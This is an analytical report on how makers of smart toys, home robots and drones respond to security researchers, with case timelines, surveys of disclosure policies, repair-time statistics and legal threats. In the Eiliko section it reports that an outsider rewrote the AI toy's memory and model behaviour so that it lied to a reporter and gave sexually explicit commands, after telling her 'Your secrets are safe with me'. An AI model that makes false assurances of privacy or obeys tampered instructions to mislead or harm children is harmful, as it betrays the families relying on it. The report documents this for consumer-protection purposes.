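Fisher-Price, part of Mattel, handled a flaw in its Smart Toy Bear much better than Spiral Toys handled CloudPets. Security researcher Mark Stanislav found that the bear could leak information about customers and their children. *This Fisher-Price Smart Toy Bear Had Data-Leak Vulnerability* (Hackett, 2016) reported the flaw on 2 February 2016, along with a similar weakness in hereO, a watch that shows families where their members are.

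Fisher-Price admitted to a vulnerability in the bear, said it had "remediated the situation", and said it had no reason to believe an unauthorised person had seen customers' information. Trend Micro's *Researchers Discover a Not-So-Smart Flaw In Smart Toy Bear* went further than the company had, saying that nobody had stolen any account information. Fisher-Price's statement gives no dates, so its claim that it acts quickly is hard to check. Still, the company named the product, accepted the finding and was careful about what it could not know, none of which Myers did a year later.

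The security firm Kaspersky had a good but slow experience with the maker of an educational robot for children, a screen on wheels with a camera and a microphone. *An educational robot security research*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes several flaws in the maker's servers. A stranger who guessed a robot's identification number could video call the child without the parents knowing. The flaws also exposed the child's name and age and the parents' contact details, and let a stranger take over the parents' account. The robot itself installed software updates without checking that they were genuine.

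Kaspersky reported the flaws on 27 March 2023. The maker accepted the report for review 17 days later, confirmed the flaws on 24 July and finished fixing them on 18 August. The process took 144 days, 54 more than the usual 90-day deadline, and 119 of those days passed before the company confirmed the flaws. It might have met the deadline if it had started repairs while it was still checking the report.

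Kaspersky nevertheless praised the maker for taking responsibility. The company had helped the researchers analyse the robot's electronics. Kaspersky's *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously* says that the maker fixed every flaw described, and advises parents to judge a product by how its maker responds to security findings. Parents cannot follow that advice here, because Kaspersky did not name the company. Withholding the name may have made the maker more willing to cooperate, but it also kept families who owned the robot from learning that strangers might have called their children.

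### Miko in 2018 and in 2026

Miko sells small robots that talk with children. Researchers reported findings about its products twice, eight years apart, so the company's handling of the two cases can be compared.

In 2018 a researcher at the security company Payatu examined the phone app for MyMiko, a learning robot from Emotix. The researcher did not own the robot and needed only the app. According to Payatu's *MyMiko*, Emotix's server gave out parents' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and children's birth dates, without checking who was asking. An attacker could also take over an account by guessing a temporary password, because the app did not limit attempts.

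Payatu reported the flaws on 22 January, sent a reminder on 30 April and extended the deadline by a month on 4 May. It sent another reminder in July and published on 30 November, 312 days after the report. By then Emotix had fixed a few of the flaws and left others open.

On 16 December 2025, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Miko with questions about how it protected children's data. After the company replied, the senators' staff recorded the network traffic of one Miko 3 robot. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026) on 11 February, the senators told Miko that it had left what appeared to be all of the robot's spoken replies open to the public, going back to December. Anyone could have downloaded the robot's side of thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations with children.

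The replies did not include the children's voices, but Senator Blumenthal's office says in *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* that they often contained names and details of the conversation. The office also says that Miko took the files offline after it received the letter, apparently on the same day.

Miko was therefore much faster in 2026, but this time it was answering senators, who had already written to its chief executive and whom few companies would leave waiting for 312 days. In both the 2026 exposure and the older one, a server gave children's data to people without identifying them. The senators asked why Miko had failed to protect the replies, and what testing the certification programme kidSAFE had done before it approved the robots. Miko had cited that certification as evidence that it followed the US law on children's privacy.

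### Bondu's two hours

Bondu sells a soft toy that uses AI models from OpenAI and Google to talk with children aged three to nine. In January 2026 a woman who had ordered two of them asked her neighbour, the security researcher Joseph Thacker, whether they were safe. Thacker brought in a friend, Joel Margolis, who searched for about half an hour before finding the web console Bondu's staff used to manage the toys. Anyone with a Google account could log in to it.

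According to *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026), the two men had access to transcripts of every conversation children had had with the toy, and to children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes. They could also restart toys and change their firmware. A second flaw let an outsider retrieve a child's profile by guessing its ID number.

Margolis emailed Bondu's support team at 4.43 p.m. on Saturday 10 January. An hour later he contacted the chief executive, Fateen Anam Rafid, on LinkedIn, and at 6.44 p.m. he sent him the full report. Bondu took the console offline at 6.54 p.m., ten minutes after the report and a little over two hours after the first email. It had fixed the console's login, the guessable profiles and other weaknesses by the next day. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, evidently by mistake, since his own article and a later letter from the Senate place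 the events in 2026.)

Bondu patched what the researchers had shown it, and its engineers then looked for similar mistakes and found a few. CISA recommends this kind of search, which Unitree seems to have skipped. Bondu also checked the console's access logs and told the researchers that nobody else had got in. It held several calls with them and began setting up a bug bounty. Thacker wrote that the Bondu team took the problem seriously and had been "great to work with".

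Margolis got a quick answer partly through luck and persistence. He had no reply yet from the support address, so he found the chief executive, Anam Rafid, on LinkedIn, and Rafid happened to be reading his messages on a Saturday evening. If Margolis had emailed support and waited until Monday, the console would have stayed open all weekend.

On 3 February, Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, sent Bondu a long list of questions. Hassan (2026) put the number of exposed transcripts at more than 50,000, citing WIRED's reporting. She asked the company whether it had told its customers, how it knew that no one else had accessed the console, and what security testing it had done before selling the toy.

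She also compared the company's promises with the findings. Bondu said on its website that it used "secure authentication" and strictly limited personal data to the staff who needed it. Thacker had learned that the whole team shared customer support work, so all of them had access. According to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026), Bondu said it had built its safety and behaviour systems over 18 months of beta testing. That testing evidently concerned what the toy might say to a child, and it did not catch that the staff login page let anyone in.

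### Eiliko and the toy that an outsider could rewrite

Sammy Azdoufal, who found the flaw in DJI's Romo vacuum in February 2026, investigated Energize Lab's small companion robot, Eiliko, with The Verge later that year. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children, and the service had also stored photographs of children at web addresses that anyone could open.

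The Verge tested this by buying an Eiliko in August. A reporter talked to it for ten minutes and asked whether it passed on what it heard, and the toy answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes.

Azdoufal could also change the robot's memory and how its language model responded. The reporter's Eiliko then claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and that the Earth was flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Some of its safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal says an attacker could have altered all 68,000 robots at once, but he did not try this. He demonstrated the changes on one robot, so the evidence that an attacker could alter the whole fleet is weaker than the evidence that one could read its conversations.

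Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure. DJI, which had faced similar findings from the same researcher and publication that February, had responded and corrected its own false statement.

Chat toys can also say harmful things without being hacked. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven of them for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two that gave sexually explicit answers and told the testers where to find dangerous objects. One, a $120 panda, listed ten places to look for knives. The filters on both toys grew less reliable as a conversation went on. These are product failures rather than vulnerabilities, but on the Eiliko a security flaw let an outsider produce the same sort of speech on purpose. A maker that tests only how its toy responds in ordinary conversation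 would miss that risk.

### Are the newer makers faster?

The cases with usable dates are these.

| Case | First reply to the finder | Time to fix | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudPets, 2016–17 | None before publication | 10 to 14 days, after extortionists had deleted the data | The toy's Bluetooth weakness, in June 2018 |
| MyMiko, 2018 | Unclear | Unfinished after 312 days | Several flaws at publication |
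| Kaspersky's educational robot, 2023 | Within 17 days | 144 days | Nothing known |
| Bondu, 2026 | Within about two hours | About two hours for the console, a day for the rest | Nothing known |
| Miko, 2026 | Unclear | Apparently the same day | Nothing known |

The two repairs in 2026 were much faster than the earlier ones, partly because the flaws were simpler to fix. Bondu only had to switch off a console, and Miko only had to remove public access to a set of files. The maker of the robot Kaspersky studied had to change how its servers handled calls, logins and accounts, and how the robot checked its updates. CloudPets is a fairer comparison, because its maker, Spiral Toys, also needed to make only one fix and had a warning in its ticket system from the second day.

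A maker's reply seems to depend more on whether the message reaches somebody with the authority to act than on the company's age. Margolis reached such a person through LinkedIn, and the senators wrote to the chief executive by name. The people who wrote to CloudPets' published addresses never reached anyone who would act. Fisher-Price, an old toy brand, accepted a researcher's finding and repaired its bear in 2016, while Energize Lab, which sells an AI companion in 2026, declined to discuss its flaw.

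Five cases are also too few to establish a trend, and they are skewed towards the newsworthy, as the vacuum cases were.

### What a fast answer cannot repair

A fast response matters when data is exposed. If Spiral Toys had responded as quickly as Bondu did, it would have closed the database a week before criminals deleted it. The usual 90-day disclosure period would have been far too long.

Response times are counted from when somebody reports the flaw, but a toy can be exposed for months before that. The CloudPets databases were open from at least 25 December, and several strangers had found them within two weeks. Bondu's console was open until a security researcher happened to learn of it through a neighbour. The company's logs showed no other visitors, which is reassuring if the logs were complete, and Hassan was right to ask how the company knew that nobody else had got in. A maker can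 disable a stolen password or update a robot's firmware, but it can't take back the transcript of a child's conversation once someone has copied it.

Thacker and Kaspersky both point out that nearly every device has flaws, and Kaspersky argues that a maker should be judged by its response to them. That standard works well for subtle mistakes, such as a weakness that appears only when several parts of a system interact, but less well for a database without a password or a staff page that admits the public. Margolis found the staff page in half an hour, and Shodan's automatic search had found the database. A company could have made the same checks before launch at almost no cost. So could whoever granted Bondu the two certifications it advertised, if their work covered security at all.

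The problem goes beyond start-ups. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) paid the consultancy 7ASecurity to test ten popular connected toys, including the Miko Mini, an Amazon tablet for children and a Huawei children's watch. Axios, which saw the findings first, reported eight toys in *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025). 7ASecurity found "widespread security and privacy weaknesses" and concluded that outsiders could misuse many such toys to spy on families or manipulate what children hear. The sample favoured well-known products, so it provides little information about the cheapest toys, which may be worse.

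Some protections work even if a company never responds to researchers. The robot that Kaspersky tested had a physical shutter over the camera, so a stranger who got through the servers would have seen nothing while it was closed. Bondu deleted its audio recordings after a set time and had built no way to listen live through the toy's microphone, so the open console exposed transcripts but not a child's voice. Thacker credited the company for both decisions and for acting quickly. He also wrote that he would probably have bought a Bondu for his own children before he found the flaw, but that it had changed his mind about smart toys in general.

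## How many makers can be reached, how many flaws are fixed, and how fast?

Most public cases come from researchers who found a flaw and wrote about it, so they reveal little about makers nobody has written about. Surveys that start from lists of companies show that most well-known smart home brands now publish a way to report a flaw, but most makers on a longer, worldwide list do not. There is less evidence on repairs. A new database lists confirmed fixes for only about half of the published flaws in robots, and few cases have dates for both the report and the repair.

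### Who publishes a contact

Copper Horse, a security consultancy, has counted disclosure policies among makers of connected devices every year since 2018. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results. For the latest edition, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) listed the makers of best-selling products from online retailers around the world and searched each maker's website for a policy. The check requires little judgement because a policy is usually either online or not, but it does not test whether anyone answers a report.

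In the latest count, 199 of 491 makers (40.5%) had a security disclosure policy. In the first count, in 2018, 9.7% of 332 makers had one. The share has risen every year except 2023, when the researchers greatly enlarged the list of makers and it fell from 27.1% to 24.0%. At the present rate, every maker would have a policy by about 2040, though the researchers expect new European rules to speed up adoption.

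New entrants lower the average. Of the 68 makers the team added in 2025, only 16 (23.5%) had a policy. That is a poor sign for consumer robots, where many of the firms are young.

The team found that only 136 makers (27.7%) had a policy that gave researchers any idea of when to expect an answer and a resolution. Six makers had policies that explicitly ruled out disclosure. The kitchenware brand Tefal still printed a link to its policy in product manuals in 2025, but the link no longer worked.

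Makers of popular products are more likely to have a disclosure policy. The team sampled up to 15 of the top makers at each of several large shops, and found policies at 86% of those in British shops, about 78% in American shops and 77% in shops elsewhere in Europe. At the toy chain Smyths, sampled in Britain, five of six makers had one. The worst gaps are among obscure sellers. Walmart's website offered a GPS tracker with no brand name and another device from a brand whose own site sold trousers, so a researcher who found a flaw in either would have had nobody to report it to.

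The survey has no category for robots or toys, but its list includes several companies that make them. Shark, Roborock, iRobot and Anker's Eufy had a policy with timelines. Ecovacs and VTech had a policy without timelines. Dreame, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, and Mattel, the owner of Fisher-Price, had no policy. SharkNinja therefore passed the full test in the year before it took 141 days to repair its vacuums' cloud service. The test shows whether a report is likely to reach a company, but gives little indication of what happens to it afterwards.

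Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, surveys a shorter list of better-known brands. *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* (Higginbotham, 2026) describes Consumer Reports' third annual survey, of 80 smart home makers. Staff searched Google for each company's name with the words "report a security vulnerability". If that failed, they read the company's privacy policy, terms of service and forums. They also sent every company a questionnaire, waited 15 days, sent a reminder and waited two more weeks.

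Higginbotham reports that 84% of makers have an easily found contact, which would leave about 13 companies without one. She names 11 such companies, which would make the share 86% (69 of 80). The difference of two companies hardly affects the result.

The share of makers with no easily found contact fell by about half from 2024 to 2025 and has not fallen since. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* (2024) found no such contact for 21 of 75 makers (28%). Its *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) put the figure at 10 of 75 (13%), and several companies confirmed that they had added a contact after the first survey came out. In 2026 the figure was 11 of 80 (14%). Seven companies, including the television maker Vizio, have had no easily found contact in all three years.

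Adoption of formal policies has stalled too. The number of makers with one rose from 51 to 53, but the sample also grew, so the share fell from 68% to 66%. Ecovacs is one of the makers that added a policy in earlier years. Mozilla's reviewers had found no way to report bugs to the company, but by July 2025 Consumer Reports listed it as having both a contact and a formal policy.

In 2026, 25 of 80 companies (31%) answered the questionnaire, down from 52 of 75 (69%) the year before. Companies that didn't answer may still respond to vulnerability reports, and those that publish their policies may see little point in describing them every year. But the drop weakens the rest of the survey, because the staff filled in missing answers from published policies where they could. Higginbotham writes that many companies now respond to researchers within three days, but that finding rests on what the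 companies say. SharkNinja's policy also promised an acknowledgement within three business days.

Consumer Reports' figure of 84% and Copper Horse's 40.5% differ partly because the surveys count different things. Consumer Reports accepts a dedicated security address as a contact, while Copper Horse requires a policy and failed three makers that published only an address. If only formal policies count, the Consumer Reports figure falls to 66%. The choice of companies probably explains most of the remaining gap, since Consumer Reports picks brands that American shoppers know and Copper Horse also includes little-known firms.

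### What happened when one team wrote to several robot makers

Two studies went beyond checking websites and reported flaws to several robot makers. In the first, Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security firm IOActive spent six months testing phone apps, operating systems and firmware from six companies and found nearly 50 flaws. IOActive named the companies as SoftBank Robotics and Asratec of Japan, UBTECH of China, ROBOTIS of South Korea, Universal Robots of Denmark and Rethink Robotics of the United States. Some make home or hobby robots and others make factory arms.

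IOActive wrote to all six makers in January 2017. In March, its *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (2017) described the flaws in general terms but left out the methods to give the makers time for repairs. IOActive published the technical details on 22 August, about seven months after it first wrote to them and more than twice the usual 90-day wait.

By then, according to Firstpost, only Rethink said it had fixed any flaws. It claimed to have fixed all but two, which affected the education and research versions of its robots, but Apa could not check because his team had no access to a Rethink robot. He reviewed software updates from the other five makers and concluded that they had fixed none of the flaws he had reported. Fortune (2017) reported that SoftBank had told IOActive it planned patches but had not released any.

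Two makers disputed how much needed fixing. Asratec said it had so far released only sample programs for hobbyists and that its commercial software would be different, according to VOA. In a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Industrial robots a security risk, warns IOActive*, UBTECH said it had "fully addressed" any concerns that did not limit developers who program its Alpha 2 robot. UBTECH did not specify in the statement how many concerns it set aside because fixing them would have limited developers.

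Nine years later, IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reported in a final tally that four of the six makers had replied, two had promised fixes that never came, and one flaw had been patched after more than a year. The tally omits the repairs that Rethink reported.

In a forum post, *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, researchers recalled a manufacturer telling them at a 2018 robotics conference, "We don’t need bounties. We don’t have flaws". This is only an anecdote, since the post names no companies and the researchers wanted robot makers to start disclosure programmes.

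The second study came from Alias Robotics, a Spanish firm that sells security for robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave an AI agent access to three consumer robots and told it only their product names. People supervised it and stepped in when its tests reached the makers' cloud services. The agent helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours, and the researchers estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours.

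Nine of the flaws were in Hookii's Neomow lawnmower, where access to one machine made it possible to reach 267 others. Twelve were in the Hypershell X, a motorised frame that people wear to help them walk, and it accepted commands from strangers within Bluetooth range. The other 17 were in HOBOT's S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot. A nearby attacker could potentially have switched off the suction that holds it to the glass. The researchers rated the severity themselves, and found two of the Hypershell flaws by reading code but did not confirm them in practice.

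The researchers tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The researchers mention no reply from Hookii or HOBOT. Hookii had at most about three months to act before publication, since some log entries from its mower date from 29 December 2025 and the study appeared in March 2026.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see Hypershell's refusal as typical of East Asian makers, who they say often ignore or decline reports from foreign researchers. Their study can't establish that, because all three robots came from China or Taiwan, with none from elsewhere for comparison. IOActive's earlier sample included a Danish company whose updates, in Apa's view, fixed nothing. Unitree, a Chinese company, answered Laflamme's first message about the Go2 within a day.

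IOActive concludes that relations between robot makers and researchers have not materially improved since 2017, but its two studies are not independent, since Apa worked on both. IOActive and Alias also both sell security services and stand to gain if robot makers look careless. Alias's paper argues that robots need AI-based defences, and Alias has a product in that field. These interests affect which robots the firms chose and how they summed up the results, though the flaws are still real and Hypershell's refusal is a direct quotation. Nine makers are also too few to give a reliable percentage for the industry.

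### How many published flaws have a known fix

A database can cover far more flaws than one team can report. Alias Robotics started one some years ago, and its paper *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes it as a list anyone can contribute to, with a 90-day deadline for new flaws. The most recent figures come from an open database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, which the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched on 2 December 2026.

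Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 255 records about robots, 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 robot flaws over a network without logging in or any action by the owner. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own assessment, not a record of attacks.

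Makers may have fixed some of the flaws in the other 128 records. Unitree has named no firmware version that closes UniPwn, its Bluetooth flaw, so a database would have little to record even if a repair had succeeded. The 49.8% is therefore best read as the minimum share of these flaws that makers have fixed. The share fixed on owners' devices could be lower, because some owners may not have installed the fixes.

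The contrast with AI software may also be partly because its repairs are easier to see. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair in the public code, while a robot maker's firmware is usually private and its cloud service always is. Robots may still get fewer repairs, but the true difference is probably smaller than 40 percentage points.

The percentage also doesn't account for how long a flaw has been public. A flaw published in early November 2026 counts the same as one that has been public for years, although its maker may not have finished fixing it yet. And the database counts records rather than companies, so a maker with 20 published flaws affects the result 20 times as much as a maker with one.

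VicOne, a security company that helped build the database, has a commercial interest in a low repair rate. It is a subsidiary of Trend Micro and sells tools for testing and protecting robots, according to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026). VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but the group's own description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, says the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise it. Because the database is open, outsiders can check how the group classified each record, which they cannot do with most security companies' statistics.

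### How long repairs took in the public cases

The only evidence of how quickly makers fix flaws comes from individual cases, since neither the surveys nor the database covers speed. The table lists 23 of these cases from fastest to slowest, followed by those with no finished fix and those without usable dates. Times run from the first report to the maker, or from publication if no earlier report is known, until a fix reached users.

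| Case | First reply | Time to fix | Type of fix | Published before the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miko, robot's spoken replies, 2026 | Unclear | Apparently the same day | Cloud | Same day |
| Bondu, 2026 | About two hours | 1 day | Cloud | No |
| DJI, customer files, 2017 | 1 day for the full report | 1 day | Cloud | No |
| Unitree Go1, 2025 | Unknown | 1 or 2 days | Cloud | Yes |
| DJI GO 4, 2020 | Unknown | 8 days | App | Yes |
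| CloudPets, database, 2016–17 | None | 10 to 14 days | Cloud | No |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | None, says the finder | About 14 days | Cloud | Partly, on social media |
| LG Hom-Bot, 2017 | Within a month | 60 days | App | No |
| Unitree G1 (UniBLEed), 2026 | Unknown | About 60 days for the cloud part | Cloud, then firmware | Only before the firmware |
| Unitree Go2, 2025–26 | Next day | 118 days | Firmware | No |
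| SharkNinja, 2026 | Within 30 days | 141 days | Cloud | Yes |
| Kaspersky's educational robot, 2023 | 17 days | 144 days | Cloud and firmware | No |
| DJI, customer accounts, 2018 | Unknown | About 180 days | Websites and apps | No |
| Ecovacs, camera PIN, 2024 | None before publication | At least 200 days | App and cloud | Yes |
| Unitree UniPwn, 2025 | Prompt | No fix found after 146 days | Firmware | Yes |
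| MyMiko, 2018 | Unclear | Unfinished after 312 days | Mostly cloud | Yes |
| CloudPets, Bluetooth, 2016–18 | None | No fix after about 20 months | Firmware | Yes |
| Ecovacs, base stations, 2025 | Unknown | More than 56 days | Firmware | For some models |
| DJI drones, 16 flaws, 2022–23 | Unknown | Unknown | Firmware | No |
| Fisher-Price, 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Eufy, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Firmware | Unknown |
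| Ghost Robotics, 2026 | Unknown | No fix reported | None known | Yes |
| Eiliko, 2026 | Maker declined press questions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first 14 cases have a finished repair and a usable time. The times, taking the longer figure where a case has two, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 8, 14, 14, 60, 60, 118, 141, 144, 180 and 200 days. The median is 37 days, halfway between the seventh and eighth values (14 and 60), and the range is from the same day to at least 200 days.

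The median of 37 days makes the makers look faster than they were because it leaves out three flaws that were still not fully fixed when last checked. Those flaws had been open for 146 days, 312 days and about 20 months. All three had already taken longer than the median, so they can be counted among the slowest cases even though their final times are unknown. Including them raises the median to 60 days across 17 cases, and the longest time has no known limit. The calculation excludes the repair of Ecovacs's base stations because "more than 56 days" could fall on either side of the median.

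Even the 60-day median depends on a few judgements. The time for Unitree's Go1 runs from the researchers' email in March 2025, but they had first messaged the company about a suspected backdoor in December 2023. Counting from that message would put the repair time at about 15 months and raise the median to 118 days, because no case falls between 60 and 118. Measuring the G1's repair time up to its firmware update would also raise the median.

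The share of cases in which makers met the usual 90-day deadline varies less, at nine of 17 (53%), or eight (47%) if the Go1 counts from 2023. Both figures are far below Project Zero's 95.5%, which mostly covers prominent companies with security staff.

Makers repaired their servers much faster than their apps or devices. Nine of the 17 cases mainly needed a cloud fix, at least for the part with a usable repair time. These took 0, 1, 1, 2, 14, 14, 60, 141 and more than 312 days, with a median of 14. The other eight needed changes to an app or a device and took 8, 60, 118, 144, more than 146, 180, at least 200 and about 600 days, with a median of about 145 days or longer. Part of the gap is due to the kind of flaw, since the quickest cloud repairs, at Bondu and Miko, were also the simplest. The slowest finished cloud repair, SharkNinja's, took 141 days, and the next slowest took 60.

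Makers that replied quickly did not always fix the flaw quickly. In seven of the 11 cases where the record shows whether the finder heard back, the maker replied within a month. Unitree answered the UniPwn researchers at once, yet nobody had found a fix 146 days later. Spiral Toys never answered the people who warned it about the CloudPets database, but closed the database within two weeks.

Publication also had mixed results. Four repairs came within about a week of publication: the Go1's key, DJI GO 4, SharkNinja's cloud service and the G1's firmware. Ecovacs fixed its PIN flaw about four months after the DEF CON talk and finished repairing its base stations 56 days after a public notice. UniPwn was still open 17 days after publication, and the CloudPets Bluetooth flaw was still open more than a year after it became public. MyMiko was published with several flaws still open, and whether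 they were later fixed is unknown.

### The cases that nobody counts

All these figures come from reports that somebody chose to publish, and at least three kinds of selection distort them.

Some makers fix flaws without publicity. Steve Blair, who leads privacy and security testing at Consumer Reports, said in 2025 that his team makes an average of 20 disclosures a year. The organisation's *How CR’s Testing Team is Boosting Security* describes some of this work, including several conversations with makers that led to better products. Few of these exchanges are reported with a date for each step, so the public cases probably make the industry look slower and ruder than it is.

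Other reports go unpublished because the maker ignored them. A busy researcher may send two emails, get no reply and move on. Legal terms can also keep flaws unpublished, since a researcher who accepts the open-ended confidentiality that SharkNinja and Boston Dynamics ask for may never be free to describe a flaw the company doesn't fix. These missing cases make the industry look better than it is. Nobody knows how many there are of either kind, so no one can correct the median for them.

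The third distortion comes from the choice of products, because researchers test what they can afford and what many people own. DJI and Unitree account for nine of the 23 cases, and for eight of the 17 behind the median, so the habits of two Chinese companies heavily influence a median that seems to describe the whole industry. Later summaries then repeat the best-known cases. For example, *Hacking Embodied AI*, from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, covers the Go1 and UniPwn flaws again.

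AI tools may reduce this third bias because they cut the time it takes to examine an unfamiliar product. Alias's agent needed only hours to examine three robots that had attracted far less attention than Unitree's. But the researchers requested no CVE numbers for the 38 flaws, arguing that the CVE system does little to get products fixed, so any count based on CVE records will miss them. If other teams do the same, the databases will become less complete even as researchers find more flaws.

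Figures that cover every report a company receives would avoid much of the problem. The bounty platform HackerOne publishes the share of reports that each client handles within HackerOne's recommended times, whether or not anyone writes about the flaw. Panesar and colleagues found that the exercise-bike company Peloton handled 11% of reports within those times and the barbecue maker Weber 33%. They caution that some of the flaws may have been hard and slow to investigate. Only 18 of the 491 makers in their survey used HackerOne, so most have no such figure.

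## How often are researchers threatened with legal action, and what protects them?

Legal threats are common across security research as a whole, but the only clear one in the public record on consumer robots, drones and toys is DJI's 2017 letter to Kevin Finisterre. Companies have far more often simply not replied to researchers. Fear of legal trouble is one reason researchers keep some flaws to themselves, so counts of published flaws are incomplete. US rules now give fairly good protection to people who take apart a device they own, but much less to anyone who gets into other customers' devices.

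### How companies apply pressure

*Research Threats*, a crowd-sourced public list, contains 75 confirmed incidents since 2000, most involving software companies, banks and public bodies. Its entries usually favor the researcher, so they are better evidence of what a company did than of whether it was justified.

A lawyer's letter is the cheapest way for a company to put legal pressure on researchers. In 2015 lawyers for the lock maker CyberLock threatened IOActive, the firm that later tested six companies' robots, with a lawsuit under US copyright law. IOActive's researcher made the threat public, and the firm published its findings a day later. In 2013 Volkswagen went to court in Britain and obtained an injunction that stopped Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham from publishing flaws that let an attacker start some of its luxury cars. His paper came out two years later.

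Some companies try to get researchers to sign confidentiality contracts. DJI would pay Finisterre a $30,000 reward only if he signed one. Skytech, which ran a student portal, threatened Ahmed Al-Khabaz with charges and jail unless he signed one. Al-Khabaz, a student, had found a flaw that exposed 250,000 student records.

A takedown demand goes to the website hosting the material, so the researcher may hear of it only afterwards. Denis Tokarev published several iPhone flaws in 2021 because he was frustrated by how Apple had handled his reports. Apple later had GitHub and Twitter remove copies of its internal documentation that he had posted. Apple had an ordinary copyright claim, but according to the list, it apparently didn't pursue anyone else who had shared the documentation on Twitter.

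Police complaints harm researchers the most. Four students who found flaws in FreeHour, a timetable app, gave the company 90 days to fix them and asked whether they qualified for a bounty. The company reported them to the police, who searched three of their homes and strip-searched them. FreeHour later said that its legal advisers had recommended the report because of the request for payment, the students' changes to the app and the "90 day ultimatum". Ninety days is the usual deadline in coordinated disclosure, but the advisers saw it as extortion.

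Terms of service and software licences can deter researchers even when no one sends a legal threat, because they apply before anyone has found a flaw. In 2013 Good Technology, a maker of phone-management software, told the security firm modzero that its licence ruled out reverse engineering and any other attempt to discover its "secret sauce".

### How many researchers receive threats

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, had a working group that surveyed security researchers. According to Dark Reading's *Inside The Vulnerability Disclosure Ecosystem*, 60% of the 414 who answered said that the threat of legal action could deter them from working with a company to disclose a flaw, but 92% took part in some form of disclosure. The often-quoted 60% figure doesn't show how many had ever received a threat. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer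 Communication Over Compensation* quotes the NTIA as saying that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it may change how researchers choose to disclose. One likely change is that they publish without warning the maker. The group's 2016 report, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, recommended better communication and fewer legal barriers to encourage researchers to report privately first.

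For *Under Pressure*, the journalists Dissent Doe (a pseudonym) and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists about actual threats. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. The report gives the share for the whole sample as half in one place and 69% in another. These figures are consistent if the 69% covers only the 86 people who had received any threat, criminal or legal, which makes 59 people, or 53% of the sample.

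Most of the threats did not lead to a lawsuit. Of the people who had been threatened, 79% had received a verbal or indirect threat, 69% had received a formal demand or letter, and 8%, about five people, reported a lawsuit.

Doe and Whittaker warn that their respondents were not a random sample, and people who have been threatened are more likely to answer. The 52% also covers threats received at any point in a career, and most of the researchers had worked in the field for seven years or more. Someone who reported a hundred flaws and received one threat is included in the 52%, so the chance that any single report leads to a threat is probably far lower.

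The survey shows that the public list misses many threats. By the lowest reading of their answers, those 59 people had received about 125 legal threats in total, while the list has 75 incidents over 26 years. Only three of the listed incidents date from 2024 or later, more likely because entries are missing than because behaviour has improved.

### What the threats do

Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the UK and the US about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. They chose researchers who had experience of legal risk, so the study can't show how common that risk is, but it does show the consequences. Some researchers had abandoned projects or withdrawn talks. Others had found flaws and told nobody, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. According to *Above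 the Parapets*, a blog post about the study, three of them reported offers of "life-changing money" for the flaws and their silence.

A company that frightens a researcher into silence may therefore leave the flaw open and make it more valuable to criminals.

Threats often fail when the researcher has support. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 73% of those who had received a legal threat consulted a lawyer, and 63% did not retract or change their work. Some of those who gave way had an employer that wanted to avoid a lawsuit, and others had no lawyer or employer to support them. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a lawyer says companies often drop a threat as soon as a lawyer steps in for the researcher. University lawyers were less reliable, because their job is to protect the university. Researchers who had worked in both universities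 and industry generally felt safer in industry. Hobbyists who take robots apart at home have neither kind of employer to support them.

### Robots, drones and toys

The list covers 75 incidents and names no maker of robots, drones or toys. The closest case is from 2015, when Gianni Gnesa withdrew a conference talk about surveillance cameras after a threat from one of the three makers he had privately warned. The list also omits DJI's letter to Finisterre, which many news outlets covered, so the absence of other robot makers is weak evidence that they never threaten researchers.

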